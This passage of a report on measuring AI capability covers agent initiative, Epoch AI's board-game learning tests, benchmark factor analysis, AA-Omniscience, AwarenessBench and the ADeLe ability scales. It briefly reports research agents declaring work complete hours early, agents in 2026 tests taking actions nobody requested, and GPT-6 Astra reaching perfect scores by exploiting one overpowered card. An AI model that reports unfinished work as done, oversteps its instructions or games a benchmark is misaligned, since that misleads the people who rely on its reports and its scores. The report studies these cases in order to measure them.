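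Running time is a poor measure of initiative. If a new model does in 20 minutes what an old one did in 40, it runs for less time but works just as independently. Anthropic also found that the rise in running time continued smoothly between model releases, which suggests that it came partly from users who trusted the agent more or gave it more ambitious tasks. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users, so they were still paying attention.

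On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest. This might be metacognition, but complex tasks also contain more decisions that belong to the user. Claude Code most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases). In another 12%, it needed a password or other access, which it could request without doubting its own reasoning. Anthropic also trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous, so the behaviour is not evidence that competence alone leads a system to ask.

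Anthropic cautions that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments. One could test this by making Claude continue without an answer in a random half of the cases where it was about to stop and ask a question. If it failed no more often without answers than with them, the questions would not have been worth asking.

The research agents sometimes had to be pushed to continue. One declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its reviewer had rejected the paper again. In the repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol, Kirgis and colleagues added a loop that sent the model back to work whenever it stopped with time and money remaining. Laplane's patients needed similar prompting. But agents can persist for a long time if the target is clear. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test in which models worked for weeks at a time to rebuild programs from scratch, and the best scored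 56%.

During other tests in 2026, agents took actions that nobody had requested. An agent can therefore show too little initiative in one setting and too much in another, and a single measure such as running time would not detect this.

### Replaying a board game

People often acquire judgement by doing a job badly and noticing what went wrong. To test whether AI systems can do this, the research institute Epoch AI had them repeatedly play an obscure board game, Earthborne Rangers. *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports the first results. The models had 10 or 30 attempts, could take notes, and knew that only the last fifth of the attempts would count. Their scores stayed roughly flat and far below those of an expert, who reached 20 of the 21 objectives.

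The main tactical problem was fatigue, which takes cards from the player's deck. When the deck runs out, the day ends. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round to fatigue and so gets about 15 rounds in a day. Random play loses 3.5 cards a round. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each lost 2.1, which left them fewer than eight rounds a day.

The models also explored too little. Players can build 32 basic kinds of deck from four backgrounds, four specialties and two roles, and the best deck may be able to score twice as much as the worst. But the models kept returning to a few kinds, just as the research agents had settled on an approach too soon. Opus 4.8 tried far fewer kinds than the older Opus 4.1. A guide with an experienced player's advice gained the models only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, although a more explicit guide later helped more.

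Newer models do learn from playing. *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Epoch AI's regularly updated page on the benchmark, now measures learning by comparing the most objectives a model reaches in either of the last two of ten games with the most it reaches when it gets only two games. In July, the gains were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained 5 objectives in one setting, and other leading models had gained between 2 and 3.

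High scores are evidence of learning only if the model does worse without practice. Epoch AI found that GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score in over half of its attempts at a game benchmark by exploiting one very powerful card. Earlier models had used the card without realising its full potential, and the best human player had used it too. Epoch AI has since banned the card because it lets players avoid much of the planning that the benchmark is meant to test.

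ARC-AGI-3 places models in unfamiliar interactive environments and measures learning by how many actions they need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline. Learning how a new environment works is therefore no longer a general weakness of the best models, at least on short tasks. Improving over many long games also depends on keeping good notes. In July, an outside audit of the board-game test found that models left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes.

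### A missing part, too little training or a limit

If the gaps in judgement came from a missing part, adding that part should close them without retraining the model. Kirgis and colleagues had already added a reviewer, a research log, budget displays and subagents that could start afresh. The agents had the tools to abandon a failing project but seldom used them for that. Memory looks more like a faulty part. When the text of a long task approaches a set limit, the system replaces it with a summary. In the board game, a lower limit raised GPT-5.5's score by 13 percentage points but reduced Claude Fable 5's by 12.

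The board-game results point more towards insufficient training, because newer models learned more from practice while still relying on notes and summaries. But Epoch AI also changed the instructions and other settings during those months, so better training may not explain the whole improvement.

Research judgement may be harder to train because nobody can score it quickly. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could provide the reward, as DeepSeek's verifier did for proofs. Their reviewer rejected two bad papers, but it might have rejected good ones too. Testing it on a mix of strong and weak unpublished papers would show whether it can tell them apart. If it can, but agents trained on its verdicts still don't learn when to abandon a project, insufficient training would be a less likely explanation for that failure.

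It would also help to change a single decision by telling the agent at hour 14 to discard its work and start again, without suggesting a new idea. If the resulting paper were much better, the agent had the necessary skill and lacked only the judgement to restart. If the new paper failed in the same way, the agent probably lacked problem-solving skill too.

The strongest evidence for a limit of the approach would be a plateau that persisted across new models, longer training and better scaffolds. In the board game, extending a run from 10 games to 18 made little difference, which is a small hint of such a plateau. Notes may stop helping after a few games because the model's weights stay fixed, or because it takes poor notes. To tell which, researchers could compare three versions of one model: one that keeps its own notes, one that receives an expert's notes on the same games, and one whose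 weights change as it plays. If only the third kept improving, fixed weights would be the likely limit.

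## Predicting capability from a list of abilities

If self-awareness, critical thinking and agency consist of parts, measuring those parts should let us predict how a system will do on a new problem, just as a mechanic can estimate how fast a car will climb a hill from its weight and engine power. With AI systems, people have usually explained the performance after seeing it. The research agents were good programmers and poor judges of evidence, but their graders learned this only by reading the failed papers.

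A list of abilities is useful for predicting capability only if the abilities vary somewhat independently. If they all rose and fell together, a single score would predict capability as well as eighteen separate scores.

### Abilities that rise together

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, a single dimension along which scores on many tests vary together. Principal component analysis is one way to find this factor. It calculates the weighted sum of test scores that varies most between test-takers, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), the first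 of these sums, called the first component, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores.

Language models show a similar pattern. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, rank models. A rank correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank in maths therefore predicts its rank in coding almost as well as its rank on another maths test.

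Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of a larger collection of scores. The first component accounted for about half of the variation, and its weights were all positive and fairly similar. The second component was only slightly larger than expected from random data. Models scored high on it if they were good at office tasks and operating a computer but relatively poor at vision and the hardest maths. The top five were all Claude models, hence the name "Claudiness", and GPT-5 was at the other end.

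If the second component is real, it suggests that skill at acting over many steps is partly independent of general ability. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced maths. But the evidence is weak, because the component also reflects vision, and Epoch AI had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models.

### How many factors there are

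Other researchers have found different numbers of factors. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, while David Ilić found one. The ADeLe Team, which developed a rival method, attributes such disagreements mainly to the models and tests that each study pooled. If every model in a study has an ability, or none does, that ability can't explain any differences between them, so the analysis won't find it.

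The range of models matters as much as the choice of tests. Imagine four models with these scores:

| | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Old model A | 20 | 30 |
| Old model B | 30 | 20 |
| New model C | 80 | 90 |
| New model D | 90 | 80 |

Across all four models, the correlation between maths and coding is 0.95, but within each generation the model that is better at maths is worse at coding. A researcher who pools the generations will therefore find a strong general factor, even though the new models alone show a trade-off. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own correlations, because some of its benchmarks cover models from 2019 to 2025 and others cover only models released since December 2024.

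Krakauer tried to measure this effect in 19 models with scores on five benchmarks. The first component accounted for 90% of the variation, and still accounted for 77% after he removed the part of each score that the model's release date could predict. So the general factor doesn't come only from new models being better than old ones at everything.

He also argues that the factor has weakened. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among those released in the next six months, and 64% among later ones, many of which had learned to reason at length. The last group contains only four models, which can differ along at most three dimensions, so even random scores would produce a large first component. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor.

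Another of his findings is less informative than it looks. When he subtracted the general factor from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a sign that general ability hides specialisation. But the general factor here is close to a plain average of the five scores. Subtracting it leaves scores that add up to roughly zero for each model, so a model that is above its own average on one benchmark must be below it on others. With five benchmarks that vary about equally, this alone makes the average correlation −1/4. The positive correlations are more interesting. Competition maths correlated with graduate-level science, and simple arithmetic problems correlated with short programming tasks.

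Even a strong general factor doesn't show that a single ability causes it. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson offered another explanation in 1916. Suppose a mind has ten independent abilities and each test draws equally on six of them, picked at random. Two tests will share 3.6 abilities on average, so their scores will correlate at 3.6/6, or 0.6, on average, even though none of the abilities is general.

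Epoch AI draws a related distinction between a "deep" world and a "contingent" one. In the deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so developers can only raise or lower performance on all of them together. In the contingent world, developers improve each ability separately, and scores rise together because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but the forecasts would differ. A model that improved at maths should also improve at a task nobody had trained it for in the deep world, but might not in the contingent one.

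Scores are therefore weak evidence about whether abilities can be separated. Cars with powerful engines usually have good brakes, so an analysis of many cars might find a general factor of quality, but a mechanic can still remove the brakes and leave the engine running.

### Knowing a lot and knowing one's limits

One can test whether metacognition improves with other abilities by comparing how many questions a model can answer with how well it detects which ones it can't. In November 2025 Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. A model gains a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer and gets nothing for declining to answer. The total is scaled to run from −100 to 100. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8, and only three models scored above zero.

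Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released the same month, answered the most questions correctly (53%) and raised the best score to 13. But it was not the best at declining questions it couldn't answer. Of the remaining 47%, it answered 88% wrongly and declined the rest. If it had declined half of that 47%, its score would have been about 30.

A model that guesses may still have information about its own uncertainty. Most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so training a model to score highly on them rewards guessing. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the model's monitoring may work while its control fails. AA-Omniscience scores only what a model does, so it can't distinguish a monitoring failure from a control failure.

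*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, none newer than 2025, on 15 abilities in four categories: metacognition, self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. Twelve high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 engineers took a shorter version. Overall, more advanced models tended to do better, and the best model scored slightly higher than the average of each human group.

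In social awareness, the median model scored 26.9% higher than the highest-scoring group of people. But the lowest-scoring group of people scored 18.1% higher than the median model in metacognition and 50.6% higher in self-awareness. Models with higher total scores tended to be worse at listing exactly which of a puzzle's facts they had used to solve it, and at giving the same answers to repeated questions about themselves.

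Some of these measures are poor stand-ins for the traits, however. To test whether a model has a stable self-image, the researchers asked it ten times for, say, its favourite ice-cream flavour. A model that says "vanilla" every time gets full marks, and so would a recording. The test of knowing one's limits has a different problem. Its score is

(right answers the model said it could give + wrong answers it said it could not give) / all questions

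A model that gets 90% of the questions right and always says it can answer scores 90% for predicting its own success, and so does a model that gets 90% wrong and always says it can't. Neither model's predictions distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Testing whether self-knowledge tracks knowledge requires a measure that separates the two, such as the one that gave Ana 0.83 for her confidence.

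The human lead in self-awareness is also hard to interpret. The researchers left two of the four self-awareness tests out of the human version because they don't suit people. On a third, recognising one's own writing, they set the human score at 100% after a pilot. People's measured scores could therefore vary on only one self-awareness test.

Li, Xu and colleagues conclude that awareness is distinct from general ability, because two models with nearly the same user rating differed by 24.2 points in awareness. But they also report that all 18 models scored between 45.8 and 66.1, a range of about 20 points, so the 24.2-point difference can't be right as stated. Their data still suggest that models of similar general ability can differ in these skills, but the size of the difference is unclear.

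### Eighteen scales for tasks and models

A forecaster needs to know about the task as well as the system. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a method that measures both on the same scales. *Nature* published the work on 1 April 2026.

The method has 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as attention, verbal comprehension and logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a task is and how long a competent person would take over it. Three of the cognitive scales belong to a group called metacognition and critical thinking:

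- identifying which information helps to solve the task;
- monitoring and regulating several lines of thought;
- recognising what one knows, what one doesn't, and what one is unsure of.

Each scale runs from 0, for a task that doesn't need the ability, to 5 or more. In one of the team's examples, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is out of the room, and the reader has to say where Sally will look for it. This task might score 4 for understanding other minds but 0 for quantitative reasoning.

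The team collected 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and had GPT-4o rate every question on all 18 scales, using written descriptions and three examples for each level. Five people rated a sample, then discussed their ratings until they agreed. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.86 on average, so it seems to have applied the scales much as people did.

A model's ability is then read off a curve. To measure Llama 3.1 405B's knowledge of natural science, for example, the team took these steps:

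1. Keep only the questions that demand at least as much natural science as anything else, so that failures are unlikely to come from some other difficulty. This left 3,785 questions.
2. Calculate the share that the model answers correctly at each level of demand.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve to these shares.
4. Find the level at which the curve crosses 50%. For this model it was 4.3.

The curve has the form

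probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

where d is how much the question demands, a is the model's ability and k is the steepness. With an ability of 4.3 and a steepness of 1, a model would succeed on 79% of questions at level 3 and 33% at level 5.

An ability measured in this way depends less on the mix of questions than an ordinary score does. Llama got 62% of the 3,785 questions right. Zhou and colleagues point out that repeating the 699 hardest questions 500 times would lower its score to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3. The measured ability also doesn't depend on which other models took the test, whereas the results of a search for general factors do.

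The scales also show what a benchmark measures. By the ADeLe Team's criteria, nine of 14 benchmarks did not properly measure any of the abilities their designers claimed they did. Some covered only a narrow range of difficulty, and many depended on abilities the designers hadn't mentioned. A forecast based on a "reasoning" test score may therefore depend on reading and general knowledge as well as reasoning.

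### How well the scales predict

The team ran 15 models on all the questions. For each model, it trained a small statistical program to predict success from a question's 18 ratings and the chance of guessing the answer. It compared these programs with two kinds that used the question's text instead. One was a language model the team trained for this purpose, and the other used a numerical summary of the words.

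The researchers measured the predictions by AUROC, the same kind of score as Ana's. Here it is the probability that the program gave a question the model got right a higher chance of success than one it got wrong. A program that predicts the same chance for every question, as someone does who knows only the model's average score, gets 0.5. The averages in the preprint, which give more weight to the more accurate models, were:

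| What the program used | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings on the scales | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Text, read by a trained language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Summary of the words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

For both familiar and new tasks, the ADeLe Team's summary after the *Nature* publication gives almost the same results for each model. A list of abilities has the advantage on new tasks, where a forecaster needs help. On familiar tasks, a language model that reads the text does equally well, probably because it learns which kinds of question a model tends to fail. That knowledge transfers less well to a new benchmark. Once GPT-4o had produced the ability ratings, training on them took four seconds per model, compared with 300 hours for the language model that reads the text.

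The stated probabilities were also fairly accurate. On new benchmarks, they differed from actual success rates by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 11 for the summary of the words and 12 for the trained language model.

Still, an AUROC of 0.75 means that the program would put one pair in four in the wrong order. *ADeLe*, a summary by Microsoft's research arm, gives a higher figure of about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. This appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks. Its AUROC on new tasks was 0.85, and AUROC isn't the percentage of correct predictions. If a model succeeds on 90% of questions, someone who always predicts success will be right 90% of the time but have an AUROC of 0.5.

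### What the scales leave out

Good predictions don't show that the 18 abilities are separate. Several scales overlap heavily: questions that demand a lot of abstraction also tend to demand logical reasoning and metacognition, and two of the correlations exceed 0.8. Zhou and colleagues found that the six most informative features predicted about as well as the full set. If two scales rise together, either can replace the other in a prediction, so a forecast might be accurate without a metacognition scale even if the task requires metacognition.

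The three scales for metacognition also measure it indirectly. For one of them, GPT-4o rated how much each question requires recognising one's limits, and the tested model then passed or failed based on its answer. A model that happened to know the answer would pass without recognising any limits. As a result, models differed relatively little on this scale. By contrast, on AA-Omniscience, which lets models decline to answer, Gemini 3 Pro lost most of its points by guessing.

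The published profiles describe older models that a buyer wouldn't choose today. The newest are OpenAI's o1 and small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The best of the 15 models also succeeded too often on level 5 questions for the team to locate the end of their curves, and newer models would presumably do better still. The team proposes a second set of levels, from 5 to 10, for harder questions.

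*ADeLe v1.0*, the official list of scales from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, has no scale for agency, which is its largest gap for this report's question. The closest is the scale for how long a task takes. The ADeLe Team notes that this scale resembles METR's later and better-known measure of the length of task a model can complete. But a long task doesn't necessarily require much agency. Translating a long document, for example, takes a person many hours but involves few choices about what to do. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that few of their questions involve interacting with something or adapting to what happens. A profile could therefore show that a model knows enough statistics to test an alarm for failing prediction models, but not whether it would give up on the alarm after 14 hours.

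A scale for agency would be hard to add, because a question has one rating and one answer, but the difficulty of a long task depends partly on what the system has already done. An agent can make the rest of its task easier by saving its work, or harder by deleting the wrong file.

### Why the parts do not simply add

Even a complete list of abilities would need a rule for combining them. Zhou and colleagues describe a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 and a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict failure because the second ability is too low, and the surplus in the third doesn't help. In other tasks, one ability can replace another. AIXI needs no model of itself because it can search every possible future, while Self-AIXI approaches the same standard by using a self-model and searching less.

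In *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026) try to describe how abilities depend on one another. They arrange 14 groups of abilities in three layers, with perception, attention and memory at the bottom, language and reasoning in the middle, and metacognition and planning at the top because they coordinate the rest. They base the arrangement on research on human development and say they haven't independently validated the dependencies. The arrangement also doesn't show how much a gain in a lower layer improves a higher one.

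The effect of adding an ability can depend entirely on the system's other abilities. For example, a solver answers 100 questions, gaining a point for each right answer and losing one for each wrong answer, as in AA-Omniscience. It gets 60 right and 40 wrong, so it scores 20. An engineer then adds a monitor that withholds 30 of the 40 wrong answers but also 10 of the 60 right ones. That leaves 50 right and 10 wrong, which doubles the score to 40.

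The engineer then attaches the same monitor to a better solver, which gets 95 questions right and scores 90 on its own. If the monitor makes errors at the same rates, it will withhold three-quarters of the 5 wrong answers and a sixth of the 95 right ones. That leaves about 79 right answers and 1 wrong one, so the score falls to about 78. The monitor now lowers the score because there are far more right answers for it to withhold by mistake.

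For a solver that is right with probability p, the monitor changes the average score per question by

0.75 × (1 − p) − p/6

This is positive only when p is below about 82%. Testing the monitor by itself would show the same quality in both cases, and no fixed number of points for "has a monitor" would give the right forecast for both solvers.

The penalty for wrong answers also matters. If each wrong answer lost 10 points instead of 1, the better solver would score 45 without the monitor and 67 with it. So whether self-criticism makes a system more capable can depend on the scoring. Kumar and colleagues' experiments on self-correction are consistent with this, since most of the benefit of their training came from models no longer changing right answers to wrong ones.

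In long tasks, an ability that looks trivial in a short test can decide the outcome. Suppose that a task has 50 steps, that the system gets each one right 98% of the time independently of the others, and that a single error ruins the result. It will succeed with probability

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%

If the system can notice and repair 80% of its errors, its error rate per step falls from 2% to 0.4%, and the probability of success becomes

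0.996⁵⁰ ≈ 82%

On a test with one step, the same repair skill would raise the score from 98% to 99.6%, which most people would ignore. Over 200 steps, it would raise the chance of success from about 2% to 45%. A small improvement in a component can therefore make a long task much more likely to succeed, without any new ability appearing.

As with the monitor, false alarms can undo much of the gain. If the system also spoils 1% of its right steps while checking them, its chance of completing all 50 steps is only 50%. The steps of real tasks also aren't independent. If the research agent that tried to build an alarm has misunderstood what would count as evidence, every later step may rest on the same mistake, and a checker that shares the misunderstanding will approve them all. Multiplying the success rates of the separate steps would then give too optimistic an estimate. It can also give too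 pessimistic an estimate, because in many tasks an early error only causes a delay.

A forecaster could account for all this by testing the solver with and without the monitor on tasks of several lengths. A statistical program can learn such interactions from enough examples, but ADeLe's examples are single questions and include no long tasks, so the program can't learn from them how much error repair helps over 200 steps.

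### Forecasts from a missing trait

People more often forecast without numbers, arguing that a task requires a certain trait, that machines lack it, and that machines therefore can't do the task. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program devoted only to chess could beat every human player. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence and might be as temperamental as a person. It might be bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry.

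In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second, a method no person could use. It could do nothing but play chess. Hofstadter was right that Deep Blue didn't have general intelligence, but he wrongly assumed that strong chess required it, because every strong player he knew of had it.

More recently, in February 2024, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models could not plan or check their own reasoning by themselves. They pointed out that a model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, whereas searching for a plan may take much more computation when the problem is harder. They had good evidence about the models of the time. GPT-4 solved about a third of a set of simple problems about stacking blocks, and almost none when the researchers replaced the names of the actions with unrelated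 words such as "attack" and "feast".

Seven months later, some of the same researchers tested OpenAI's o1-preview, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones, but only about a quarter of a harder set of problems that needed at least 20 steps. The model still did a fixed amount of computation for each token, but it used many more tokens. The researchers regarded it as a different kind of system from those they had described. That is a fair description of how it was trained, but it makes the original claim of little use for predicting what the next year's models would do. In late 2025, Augusto Corrêa and colleagues found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning problems as LAMA, a well-established planning program, although its results were worse on disguised ones.

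The 2026 results fit the claim less well. Models have worked for weeks at a time to rebuild programs, and GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than people to master unfamiliar environments. Yet one of the research agents whose papers were rejected wrote a sensible plan and abandoned it within hours. For such a system, "can it plan?" has no single answer, but a narrower question does, such as whether it can find a 20-step sequence of actions in a setting with known rules.

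The claim that models can't criticise themselves has a similar history. In October 2023, Kaya Stechly, Matthew Marquez and Kambhampati reported that GPT-4 was no better at checking solutions to a colouring puzzle than at producing them, and that its results got worse when it relied on its own criticism. Huang's team found much the same in school maths that month. Both studies were accurate about GPT-4, and Huang's team included the word "yet" in its paper's title. But the claim is no longer true of language models in general. DeepSeek trained a prover to assess its own proofs in 2025, and in 2026 Astra found subtle errors in physicists' written solutions.

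The warning behind the claim has held up better than the claim itself. Three of the ten proofs that Astra submitted to First Proof in October 2026 were wrong, even though withholding them would have earned a better score. Kambhampati and colleagues also recommended combining language models with outside checkers, and developers have had considerable success doing so. This advice was based on which abilities were unreliable at the time and, unlike their forecast, did not assume that those abilities would stay unreliable.

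ADeLe suggests that such forecasts also go wrong because people tend to treat a trait as present or absent, when the tests they rely on require very different amounts of it. Microsoft reports that the same model can score above 90% on reasoning tests with low demands and below 15% on those with high demands. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) concludes that both sides of the dispute over whether AI can reason were partly right, because they were discussing tests of different difficulty. A sceptic who sees a model fail at level 5 and an enthusiast who sees it succeed at level 2 can make opposite forecasts even if they agree about every result.

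Inferring a trait from success at a task is no more reliable than the reverse. DeepSeek's prover could write difficult proofs but could not judge them.

Three famous cases can't show how often forecasts based on a missing trait fail, because people remember striking mistakes and forget predictions that came true. For a fairer record, researchers could collect forecasts about specified tasks before the outcomes are known, each with a date, a required level of performance, and a statement of whether the system may use tools or outside checkers. They could then compare the forecasts based on missing traits with two simple baselines, ADeLe's predictions and a continuation of the trend in general capability. If the trait-based forecasts did no better than the trend, the traits might still help explain a system's failures, but they wouldn't help predict what it will be able to do next.
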